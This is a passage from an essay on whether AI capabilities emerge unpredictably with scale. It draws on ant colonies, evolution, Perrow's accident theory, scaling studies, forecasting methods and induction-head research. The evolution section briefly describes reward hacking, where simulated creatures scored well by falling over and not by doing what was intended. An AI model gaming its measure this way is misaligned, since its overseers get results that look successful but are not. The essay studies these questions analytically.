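| **Step 2** | 0° | 4° | 11° | 17° |
| **Step 3** | 2° | 5° | 11° | 14° |

In Reynolds's simulation of flocking, each bird responds to its neighbours, so by the third step the first bird has begun to turn because of the fourth. The flock arises from these interactions, but Reynolds foresaw it, because he wanted flocks for computer animation and wrote the rules to get them. Writers on emergence nevertheless often use flocking as an example of unexpected order.

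Ants provide a less comfortable example. An ant that walks between its nest and some food leaves a chemical trail, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and other biologists tested this around 1990 by giving colonies of Argentine ants two routes across a bridge. They found that the ants' choices roughly fitted a formula. If A ants have already taken the first branch and B the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first is

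(20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)

The first ant chooses between the two branches at random. If the first five all happen to go left, the sixth goes left with a probability of 61%. After twenty have gone left and none right, the probability is 80%. If the branches are equally long, the colony therefore ends up mostly using one of them, and which one is a matter of chance. If one branch is shorter, the ants that take it return sooner, so its trail builds up faster and the colony usually settles on it, even though no ant compares the two lengths.

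An observer who knows the formula can predict that the colony will concentrate on one of two equal branches, but not which one. When the experimenters opened a short branch only after the ants had established a trail on a long one, the colony generally stayed on the long one. Army ants have the same habit of following, and those that lose contact with their column sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion. A rule that works well in the usual conditions can thus do great harm in unusual ones, which is closer to the worry about foundation models than anything in the behaviour of crystals.

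### Evolution

Of these systems, evolution most closely resembles training, because both select for results and leave open how an organism or a model achieves them. Organisms differ, they pass many of their differences on to their offspring, and some differences help them leave more offspring. Even a small advantage can spread a gene through a population, without anyone knowing what the gene does. If organisms with a certain gene leave 1% more offspring than the others, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation. In a simple model where each organism has one copy of each gene, the share of carriers rises from 0.1% to 99.9% in about 1,400 generations.

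Selection for one effect can bring others with it. The sickle-cell gene is common in places with malaria because one copy protects people against it, but two copies cause a serious blood disease.

People have also run evolution on computers, where they choose the measure of success. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of blocks, and selected the ones that moved fastest. He had to guard against creatures that gained speed by falling over. They scored well on his measure without doing what he intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

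Training and evolution differ in ways that could make training either more or less predictable. Gradient descent calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, whereas mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs. Developers also choose the training data and the objective, and they can stop a run, inspect the model and start again. But biologists have had millions of species to compare, and evolution usually changes them slowly. Evolution gives good reason to expect that a selection process will sometimes produce things its designers did not want, but no estimate of how often gradient descent will do so.

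### Emergence as a prior expectation

Jacob Steinhardt, who criticised the Stanford group's definition of emergence in 2021, applied Anderson's slogan to machine learning in 2022. He listed four cases where a change in quantity had produced a change in kind. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data at all. More computing power and data allowed deep networks to overtake simpler methods. Larger language models became capable of in-context learning. Finally, some small networks suddenly began to answer unseen examples correctly, long after they had memorised their training examples. Steinhardt concluded that people should expect more such changes, including new kinds of failure.

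Steinhardt admitted that four cases are not many to extrapolate from. He therefore looked at how common such changes are in other sciences to form a prior, an estimate made before looking at the evidence. He found examples nearly everywhere. Uranium sustains a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. DNA can store a genome, which small molecules cannot. A few ants wander about and starve, but a large number form a colony that supports itself. He concluded that emergence should be the default expectation for machine learning, and wrote that the survey had changed his view about as much as the four historical cases had.

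A list like this is good evidence that growth often leads to something new, but not of how often, because people collect examples of emergence and not cases where only the quantity changed, such as a larger heap of gravel or a longer fence. The examples also differ in how suddenly the change happened. Steinhardt noted that economic specialisation develops gradually as populations grow.

Several of them did not surprise the people involved, either. When Enrico Fermi's group built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added each layer of uranium and graphite, and predicted roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. Like the second way of watching a random graph, their method tracked a quantity that grows as the threshold approaches.

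Steinhardt was less sure which science is the right comparison. He asked whether findings from systems already studied would still hold after the next qualitative change. In physics they generally do, because of symmetries and conservation laws, and he thought many findings in biology carry over too. Economics is notorious for results that hold in one place and fail in another. Like economics, machine learning studies complex systems, but its researchers can run controlled experiments quickly and cheaply, which economists cannot. For that reason he leaned towards biology and physics, though he said he could be wrong. He proposed to judge by whether researchers found robust regularities in machine learning over the following five years.

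The choice of comparison matters more than the number of examples. If machine learning is like physics, developers can expect surprises at first and reliable forecasts later, but if it is like economics, a pattern that has held for years may fail when people rely on it.

### Accidents in tightly linked systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in engineered systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that events follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

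His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Each fault was minor and understandable by itself.

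Some systems have only one of the two properties. A university has complex interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so people usually have time to notice a problem and deal with it. A dam is tightly coupled but comparatively simple. Perrow thought accidents were unavoidable only in systems with both properties. He also warned that adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

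Foundation models plausibly increase interactive complexity, because their developers have no complete specification of what a model will do and homogenization puts the same model into many systems that look independent. Coupling depends much more on how people deploy the model. The same model can be part of a loosely coupled system, such as a program that drafts letters for a clerk to check, or a tightly coupled one, such as a program that reads messages, moves money and passes instructions to other programs within seconds. Perrow's theory therefore suggests leaving time and room for somebody to intervene, which does not require anyone to predict the model better.

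The theory is hard to test, since a critic can always point to something that people should have noticed. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote a warning, but it did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The accident could have been foreseen, although complexity made it harder to understand while it was happening. In Merton's terms, much of the blame belongs to error and poor communication.

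### How far language models fit the pattern

Krakauer and colleagues tested claims about language models against what complexity scientists require of the systems they call emergent. They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components of a general kind produces a new internal organisation, which a new and economical description can capture.
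- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly as some controlling quantity varies, and its new organisation lends itself to a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases:** it develops a kind of internal alphabet, a set of basic elements from which it can encode regularities.
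- **Generalisation:** what it acquires for one task can be used to solve different ones.

A random graph meets the first two of the five criteria. Above the threshold, we can learn most of what we want to know about how well connected the network is from one number, S. A sudden rise in a language model's test score does not show that any of the five criteria is met, and Krakauer and colleagues explain how a score could jump without any reorganisation. A program that lacks its last essential piece fails completely, then works as soon as somebody adds it. If training assembles something like a program inside a network, the score might jump at the final step even though that step is quite an ordinary change to the network. They consider evidence from inside the models to be more relevant but still incomplete, including signs that a network trained on Othello moves had formed a representation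 of the board.

They also distinguish two sources of complexity. In what they call knowledge-out emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, as when atoms form a crystal. In knowledge-in emergence, a system that learns or adapts takes in structure from a complicated environment. The nodes of a random graph are interchangeable, whereas training adjusts each of a language model's billions of parameters individually, using an enormous quantity of human writing. The model's complicated behaviour may therefore reflect complicated input, and comparisons with crystals or water are not evidence against this.

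This distinction weakens many popular analogies, but it does not rule out emergence in language models. Krakauer and colleagues also class real flocks and ant colonies as knowledge-in, because evolution shaped the individual birds and ants, yet they accept both as emergent. They ask anyone who claims emergence in such a system to describe the local mechanism as well as the large-scale result. Biologists can do this for ant trails, but nobody can yet do it for most abilities of language models.

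Their third objection concerns the word "scale". When ice melts, the quantity that changes is temperature, which is a single number. Graphs of a language model's ability also show scale as a single number, but it stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of interdependent text, or both. Two models of the same size can have different training data, and an ability can appear at different sizes in different families of models, as Steinhardt also noted when he compared GPT-2 with GPT-3. A threshold observed in one family may therefore not predict the threshold in another.

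This objection is a strong reason not to compare a graph of test scores to water freezing, but a weaker reason to think that no quantity could play the role of temperature for language models. Temperature summarises the motion of many molecules, and physicists trust it because it predicts how matter will behave. A single number that predicted language models' abilities equally well, across different sizes and training data, would deserve the same trust, but only measurement can show whether one exists.

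Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that physical transitions depend on quantities such as temperature rather than on scale, and that definitions based on the shape of a graph are superficial. But he still holds that the abilities of language models are emergent in the full sense, like collective phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. Translating a sentence, for example, takes many artificial neurons working together, and nobody can deduce that ability from a description of what each neuron does. He likens this to Bedau's weak emergence, with training in place of simulation.

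A pocket calculator meets the first two of these criteria, since no single transistor can multiply. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, that nobody can deduce the whole from the parts. On this point Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion could change the course of training as much as choosing all the starting parameters afresh. Havlík compares this to the weather, where tiny differences in today's conditions lead to completely different weather some weeks later.

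The comparison with weather also counts against the conclusion that abilities are unpredictable. Meteorologists can confidently predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Sensitivity to small changes makes a trained network's exact parameters unpredictable, but its abilities could be either hard to predict, like the weather, or easier to predict, like the climate. Havlík thinks it is probably impossible to predict before training which abilities a model will have. But he also reports that the loss falls along a smooth and predictable curve as models grow, and he approves of a comparison between such curves and the gas laws. By his own account, then, a fully emergent system can still have important properties that people can forecast.

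Krakauer and colleagues also say that human intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few compact ideas, such as the inverse square law, to many problems, whereas a system that merely has many abilities is like a large collection of calculators. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human expertise looks like the collection of calculators. In one classic experiment, people read a story about a general who divides an army and attacks a fortress from several directions. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is the same, but in one version only 3 of 15 people found it without a hint. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players adapt to arbitrary rule changes less easily than weaker players do. Kilov concludes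 that an "archipelago of experts", a mass of specialised skills with no unifying principles, could count as general intelligence.

His evidence is a serious problem for the contrast with people, but it does not affect the five conditions or the objection about scale. It also complicates forecasting, because a model that really is an archipelago might lack the short description that makes a reorganised system easier to predict. Its performance on one skill would reveal little about its performance on another, so developers would have to test its skills one by one and would miss any they had not thought to test. The models most likely to surprise their developers would then be the ones that are not emergent in the complexity scientists' sense.

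### What carries over from one system to another

Random graphs, a well-understood case, show that steady growth in a system's ingredients can sharply change some of its behaviour, and that people can predict such a change even if nobody designed it. This does not establish how often a larger language model will acquire a new ability, at what size, or whether the ability will be harmful.

A numerical result from one system applies to another only when the two share a mechanism. In a simple model of an epidemic, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease obeys the same equation as the share of nodes in the giant group, with c as the number of people each early case infects. If c is 2, about 80% of the population catches the disease. The equation works for both because infections spread from person to person just as a connected group extends from node to node.

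Even an analogy between two kinds of network can give a wrong prediction if their mechanisms differ slightly. Erdős and Rényi offered their random graph as a simplified model of how railway, road and electricity networks grow, and said that a realistic version would have to drop the assumption that all links are equally likely. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* shows how much that assumption matters. Two film actors who have both worked with the same colleague have also worked with each other about 20% of the time. In a random graph of the same size and average number of links, the figure would be 0.025%.

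Real networks also tend to have a few nodes with many links, which changes the threshold at which a giant group forms. Suppose that 1% of nodes have ten links each, 50% have one and the rest have none. By the condition that Newman gives for such networks, a giant group forms even though the average is 0.6 links per node. An engineer using the original model's threshold of 1 would have expected small, separate groups.

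A random graph resembles a language model far less than it resembles a network of film actors. Some researchers have tried to close this gap with percolation models of learning, which treat the facts or skills that a neural network acquires as nodes and predict when enough of them will connect. These models turn the analogy into a hypothesis about mechanism that experiments on trained networks can contradict.

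## Measurements across model sizes

Researchers have plotted language models' abilities against the computation used in training and the loss the trained model reaches. Either quantity might act like temperature in melting ice, with abilities changing abruptly at a threshold. Some of the graphs show sudden jumps, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether these reflect changes in the models or result from how the tests are scored, and about whether they can be predicted.

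### How a scaling study works

In a scaling study, researchers train a family of models that differ in size but share a design and, as far as possible, training data. They give every model the same test and plot the scores. The horizontal axis usually shows training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, and it is logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies the computation by the same factor. A common estimate is

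C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to improve it. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The 13-billion-parameter version read as much text and needed 2.3 × 10²².

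If the vertical axis shows loss, the points tend to lie on a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues fitted the formula

L = (N₀/N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

to models that had plenty of data, where N₀ is a constant. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by about 0.84, whatever size it was before. According to Wei and colleagues, curves of this kind span more than seven powers of ten. Later formulas add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

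Scores on particular tasks are often much less regular, and GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard example. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and tested each on 2,000 random problems of each type. In three-digit addition, the largest model got 80% right, the second largest got 8%, and the other six all got about 1% or less. The largest model was perfect at two-digit addition but got only about 25% right with four digits and 9% with five.

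Memorization does not explain these scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which is the kind of mistake a system makes when calculating.

On a graph, the addition scores look flat until the largest model, where they rise sharply. That model has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, with no model in between, so the ability to add may have appeared abruptly within that gap or improved steadily across it. The graph also doesn't show variation between seeds, because there is only one model at each size.

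### The 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues gathered results like these from earlier papers. In practice, they counted an ability as emergent if models scored close to random guessing up to some scale and well above it beyond that. Their main examples were eight tasks that five families of models had attempted after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. In a blog post later that year, Jason Wei listed 137 emergent abilities, 67 of them BIG-Bench tasks, so at most about a third of that collection counted as emergent.

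The survey gives the scale at which each ability first appeared:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
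| Truthful answers to questions that invite common errors | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is about 28,000 times the first, so there is no single size at which models start to acquire new abilities. The table records the size at which a score began to rise, and a model of that size can still be poor at the task. For example, GPT-3's addition is listed at 13 billion parameters, where the score was 8%.

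The thresholds also vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although both had used more computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better data, including more code and more languages, and from a design that split numbers into digits. They also report that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

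GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the word-meaning test when it had one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected its design, in which the model reads text only from left to right, and proposed a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Experts had mistaken flat scores across model sizes for a permanent limit, and PaLM later passed the test with the same left-to-right design and far more computation.

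Wei and colleagues' claim that extrapolating from smaller models would not reveal these abilities is close to true by definition, because extrapolating a flat line at chance gives another flat line. In a random graph, the share of nodes in the largest group is just as poor a predictor of the giant group, but the average group size rises well before the giant group forms. The next question is whether some other measurement of language models also changes with size while the score is still at chance.

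### The metric objection

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that there is usually a measurement on which models improve gradually with size. They attributed the apparent jumps in ability to marking schemes that give no credit for partly correct answers.

Suppose a correct answer consists of four tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of an exact answer is then p⁴, and the average number of wrong tokens is 4(1 − p):

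| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Exact answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 81% | 0.2 |

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the number of wrong tokens falls by more than a third, but the share of exact answers stays close to zero. A small test increases the contrast, because a model at p = 0.2 would most likely score exactly zero on 100 questions, and a reader of the graph would conclude that it had no ability.

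Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the curves became smooth. When they kept the exact-answer score but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced jumps deliberately, for instance by training simple image-compression networks and counting an image as reproduced only if the error was below a fixed cut-off.

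Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because they also occurred in multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

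But multiple-choice scores can also jump suddenly, because a model gets credit for a question only if it gives the right option the highest probability. A model that gives the right option 24% and a wrong one 30% scores zero, while a model that gives them 31% and 29% scores one. If many questions cross this threshold at about the same scale, the total score rises sharply. The score also depends on the wrong options, since the right option's probability can rise from 24% to 30% and the model will still score zero if a wrong option has risen to 40%. Researchers who tracked these probabilities across many model families found that the share given to wrong options fluctuates with computation, which helps explain why multiple-choice scores are harder to extrapolate than loss.

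### What survives the objection

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. The same arithmetic applies to a long job. A program that completes each of twenty steps with 95% reliability finishes the job 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. A developer tracking the reliability of single steps would see a small improvement, while a customer would see a product that had started to work. Both observations are accurate, but if the job is harmful, the exact-answer score is the one to worry about.

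Critics of the objection also point out that researchers found the smooth measures after the jumps. GPT-3's addition scores show why this matters. If each sum has four independent parts, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to a 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95 chance of getting each part right, which is a rise without a sudden jump. A forecaster who extended a line through the first two values would have expected the largest model to add almost perfectly, which is much closer to the truth than a flat line. But the choice of four parts relies on hindsight, and the parts are not independent, because a mistake in carrying affects the next digit. Wei and colleagues had the loss figures for their six tasks and still could not tell from them at what scale the scores would rise.

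I think this reply succeeds against the claim that the early jumps were predictable at the time.

It is much weaker against the claim that later jumps can be predicted, since a measure found after one jump is available before the next.

Some jumps in performance remain under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints saved during training. When they plotted scores against loss, the three sizes fell on roughly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one at the same loss. Scores improved steadily on some tasks, but on others, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. For the multiple-choice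 tests, this threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong.

This is good evidence that not every jump comes from how answers are scored. It also makes jumps easier to handle, because a developer can follow one number across models of different sizes. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to that group's text and tokenization, and the group found it by training models that had already crossed it.

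GPT-3's ability to add is induced whether one counts exact sums or correct digits, because nobody wrote an addition routine into the model. Training also induced the ability to answer trivia questions, which Wei and colleagues mention improved smoothly with size. Explicit programming can also produce a jump. If a company connected a hand-coded calculator only to its largest model, addition scores would jump sharply at that size.

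### Predicting scores in advance

A typical forecast has two steps. The forecaster first predicts the loss of a large model from small ones, and then converts the loss L into a score with an S-shaped formula such as

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up and k sets the steepness. Take a four-option test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, and let L₀ be 1.0 and k be 10. Models with losses of 1.5 and 1.3 score 25.5% and 28.6%, while a model with a loss of 0.7 scores 96%. A forecaster who has only the first two models must work out L₀ and k from a difference of three points, which chance variation in the test can easily swamp. Many combinations of L₀ and k fit the flat part of the curve about equally well and disagree about where it ends.

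According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. The second prediction excluded the 15 hardest problems, and the method only works for problems that small models solve at least occasionally.

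A model's average score over many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores over a tenfold increase in computation. His forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for a combined score over many hard BIG-Bench tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Another group predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on eight common tests. The forecasts were within 2 points on four of the tests. The average error was 6.9 points on the other four, where a model's score varied a good deal from one checkpoint to the next.

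Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely alter the trend.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tackled the hardest case, where every available model still performs at chance. They fine-tuned small models on examples of the task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. More examples move the threshold further. By measuring how the threshold moved with the number of examples, they estimated where it would lie with hardly any. They tried this on four tests and, in the best cases, predicted the jump from models trained with a quarter of the computation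 it required. A fourfold gap would give useful warning, but the gap between GPT-3's two largest versions was more than three times as large.

All these methods require an existing test. Wei and colleagues say that people probably do not know the full range of tasks that a model can do from a prompt, and a forecaster cannot extrapolate a curve for a task that nobody has thought of. The methods therefore make a model's performance on known tasks less surprising, but they do not help forecasters anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

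### Pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, a frontier developer published its own loss figures for the first time in years. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, which OpenAI measures on internal code that it keeps out of training.

GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI began giving it open mathematical problems. The typical probability of the correct token rose only modestly across these models, from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. But small gains multiply over a long text, as in the four-token example. Over 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the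 actual text about three million times more probable.

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He proposes loss as an industry-wide measure of progress, so he had little reason to understate how informative it is.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, because so much else about the models was improving over the same period. Figures from a rival company support that doubt. Jared Kaplan, whose group fitted the 2020 formula, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts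 tasks, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Kaplan compared losses with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
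| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and the second-lowest score. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same mismatch, with scores rising from 130 to 140 and almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss performed about equally, but they compared models straight out of pretraining, so their result no longer covers the models people use.

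The loss itself then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The horizontal axis of that graph shows release dates, so the bend does not mean that the relation between loss and computation broke down. A developer can depart from an old trend by spending more or by finding better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. The data fit this account fairly well. As thezvi notes, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost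 three years apart, so the old trend was mostly a plateau. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

Part of the pattern may come from measuring loss per token. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A text with a total loss of 900 has a loss per token of 0.9 if it splits into 1,000 tokens and 1.0 if it splits into 900. A change to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress around 2024, if OpenAI did not correct for it. The change would not explain a steep fall two years later among models that all split text the newer way.

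Equal falls in loss may also differ in importance. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. If that floor is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the loss above the floor, but if it is 0.7, the same fall removed 71%. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller gains in loss to bring larger and larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, which would make a smooth loss curve an increasingly poor guide to future abilities.

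Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a developer would reach that range in about three years at the old rate and in about five months at the new one. Pachocki does not know what the abilities will be, and writes that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

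## Training experiments and studies of model internals

Test scores and loss measure only a model's outputs. Researchers can also save copies of a network as it trains, find out what changed inside it when an ability appeared, and repeat the run with a different seed. They mostly do this with small models, because training a frontier model many times is too expensive. The case they understand best is in-context learning, which the Stanford group used in 2021 as its main example of emergence in a foundation model.

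### Two heads that copy

In a Transformer, information passes from one token to another through components called attention heads, and each layer of the network has several. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query q by the key k of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. Leaving out a scaling constant, it then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

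weight on token j = exp(q·kⱼ) / (exp(q·k₁) + … + exp(q·kₙ))

The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these weights. If one token out of ten scores 5 and the others score 0, that token gets 94% of the weight, and researchers say the head attends to it. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody decides what a head will attend to.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two such heads can continue a pattern from earlier in the text. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the model reads "The Dursleys" as the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose that the name has appeared once and the text has just reached "urs" again:

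1. In an early layer, one head attends from each token to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a second head compares the current token, "urs", with the information that the first head copied. The best match is the first "leys".
3. The second head copies "leys" to the current position, which makes it more probable as the next token.

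The second head is called an induction head. Together the two heads carry out a simple procedure that nobody programmed, and it works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as it does early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, although no change in the training settings was scheduled then.

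The new ability caused a new kind of mistake. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because the copying mechanism made them more likely to predict "D".

Timing alone does not show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. The second head has to read what the first one wrote, so a model with one layer cannot contain the mechanism, and their one-layer models never gained much in-context learning. They then changed the design so that a single head could match on the previous token:

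new key = a × this token's key + (1 − a) × the previous token's key

Each head learned its own value of a, between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In another test, switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the second test on larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted these sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

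Better prediction of later tokens is a broad measure of in-context learning, and learning a task from a few examples may take more than copying. Olsson and colleagues saw some induction heads also match patterns that were only similar, and suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too. Their evidence for large models was only correlational. They noted that the network might be learning how to combine layers in general when induction heads form, which would produce these heads and other useful mechanisms together.

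### The data that induce it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. Each training sequence showed eight labelled handwritten characters, drawn from many alphabets, and then a ninth to identify. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels in its parameters or find the answer earlier in the sequence. For the test, the researchers used characters the network had never seen and reassigned the labels for each sequence, so the network could only find the answer earlier in the sequence.

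Networks learned to use the sequence when the data were "bursty", meaning the same character tended to occur several times close together, and when there were many different characters, each rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Letting a character's label vary between sequences also helped. Some networks used the sequence at first but drifted towards memorising as training went on.

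Large language models both memorise information during training and use information in their input, and Chan and colleagues found one kind of data that produced both behaviours. When they made the second most common character half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, the network memorised the common characters and used the input sequence for new ones. Words in natural languages roughly follow this distribution. The network's design also mattered, since two older kinds of network, trained on the same data with the same number of parameters, never did better than chance on the new characters.

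This result partly addresses Rogers and Luccioni's worry about unread training data, because a short program can measure how bursty a collection of text is. A developer who knew the result could have predicted that training on ordinary text would encourage in-context learning more than training on evenly balanced examples would.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified Transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make that time about four times as long.

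### Identical models, different seeds

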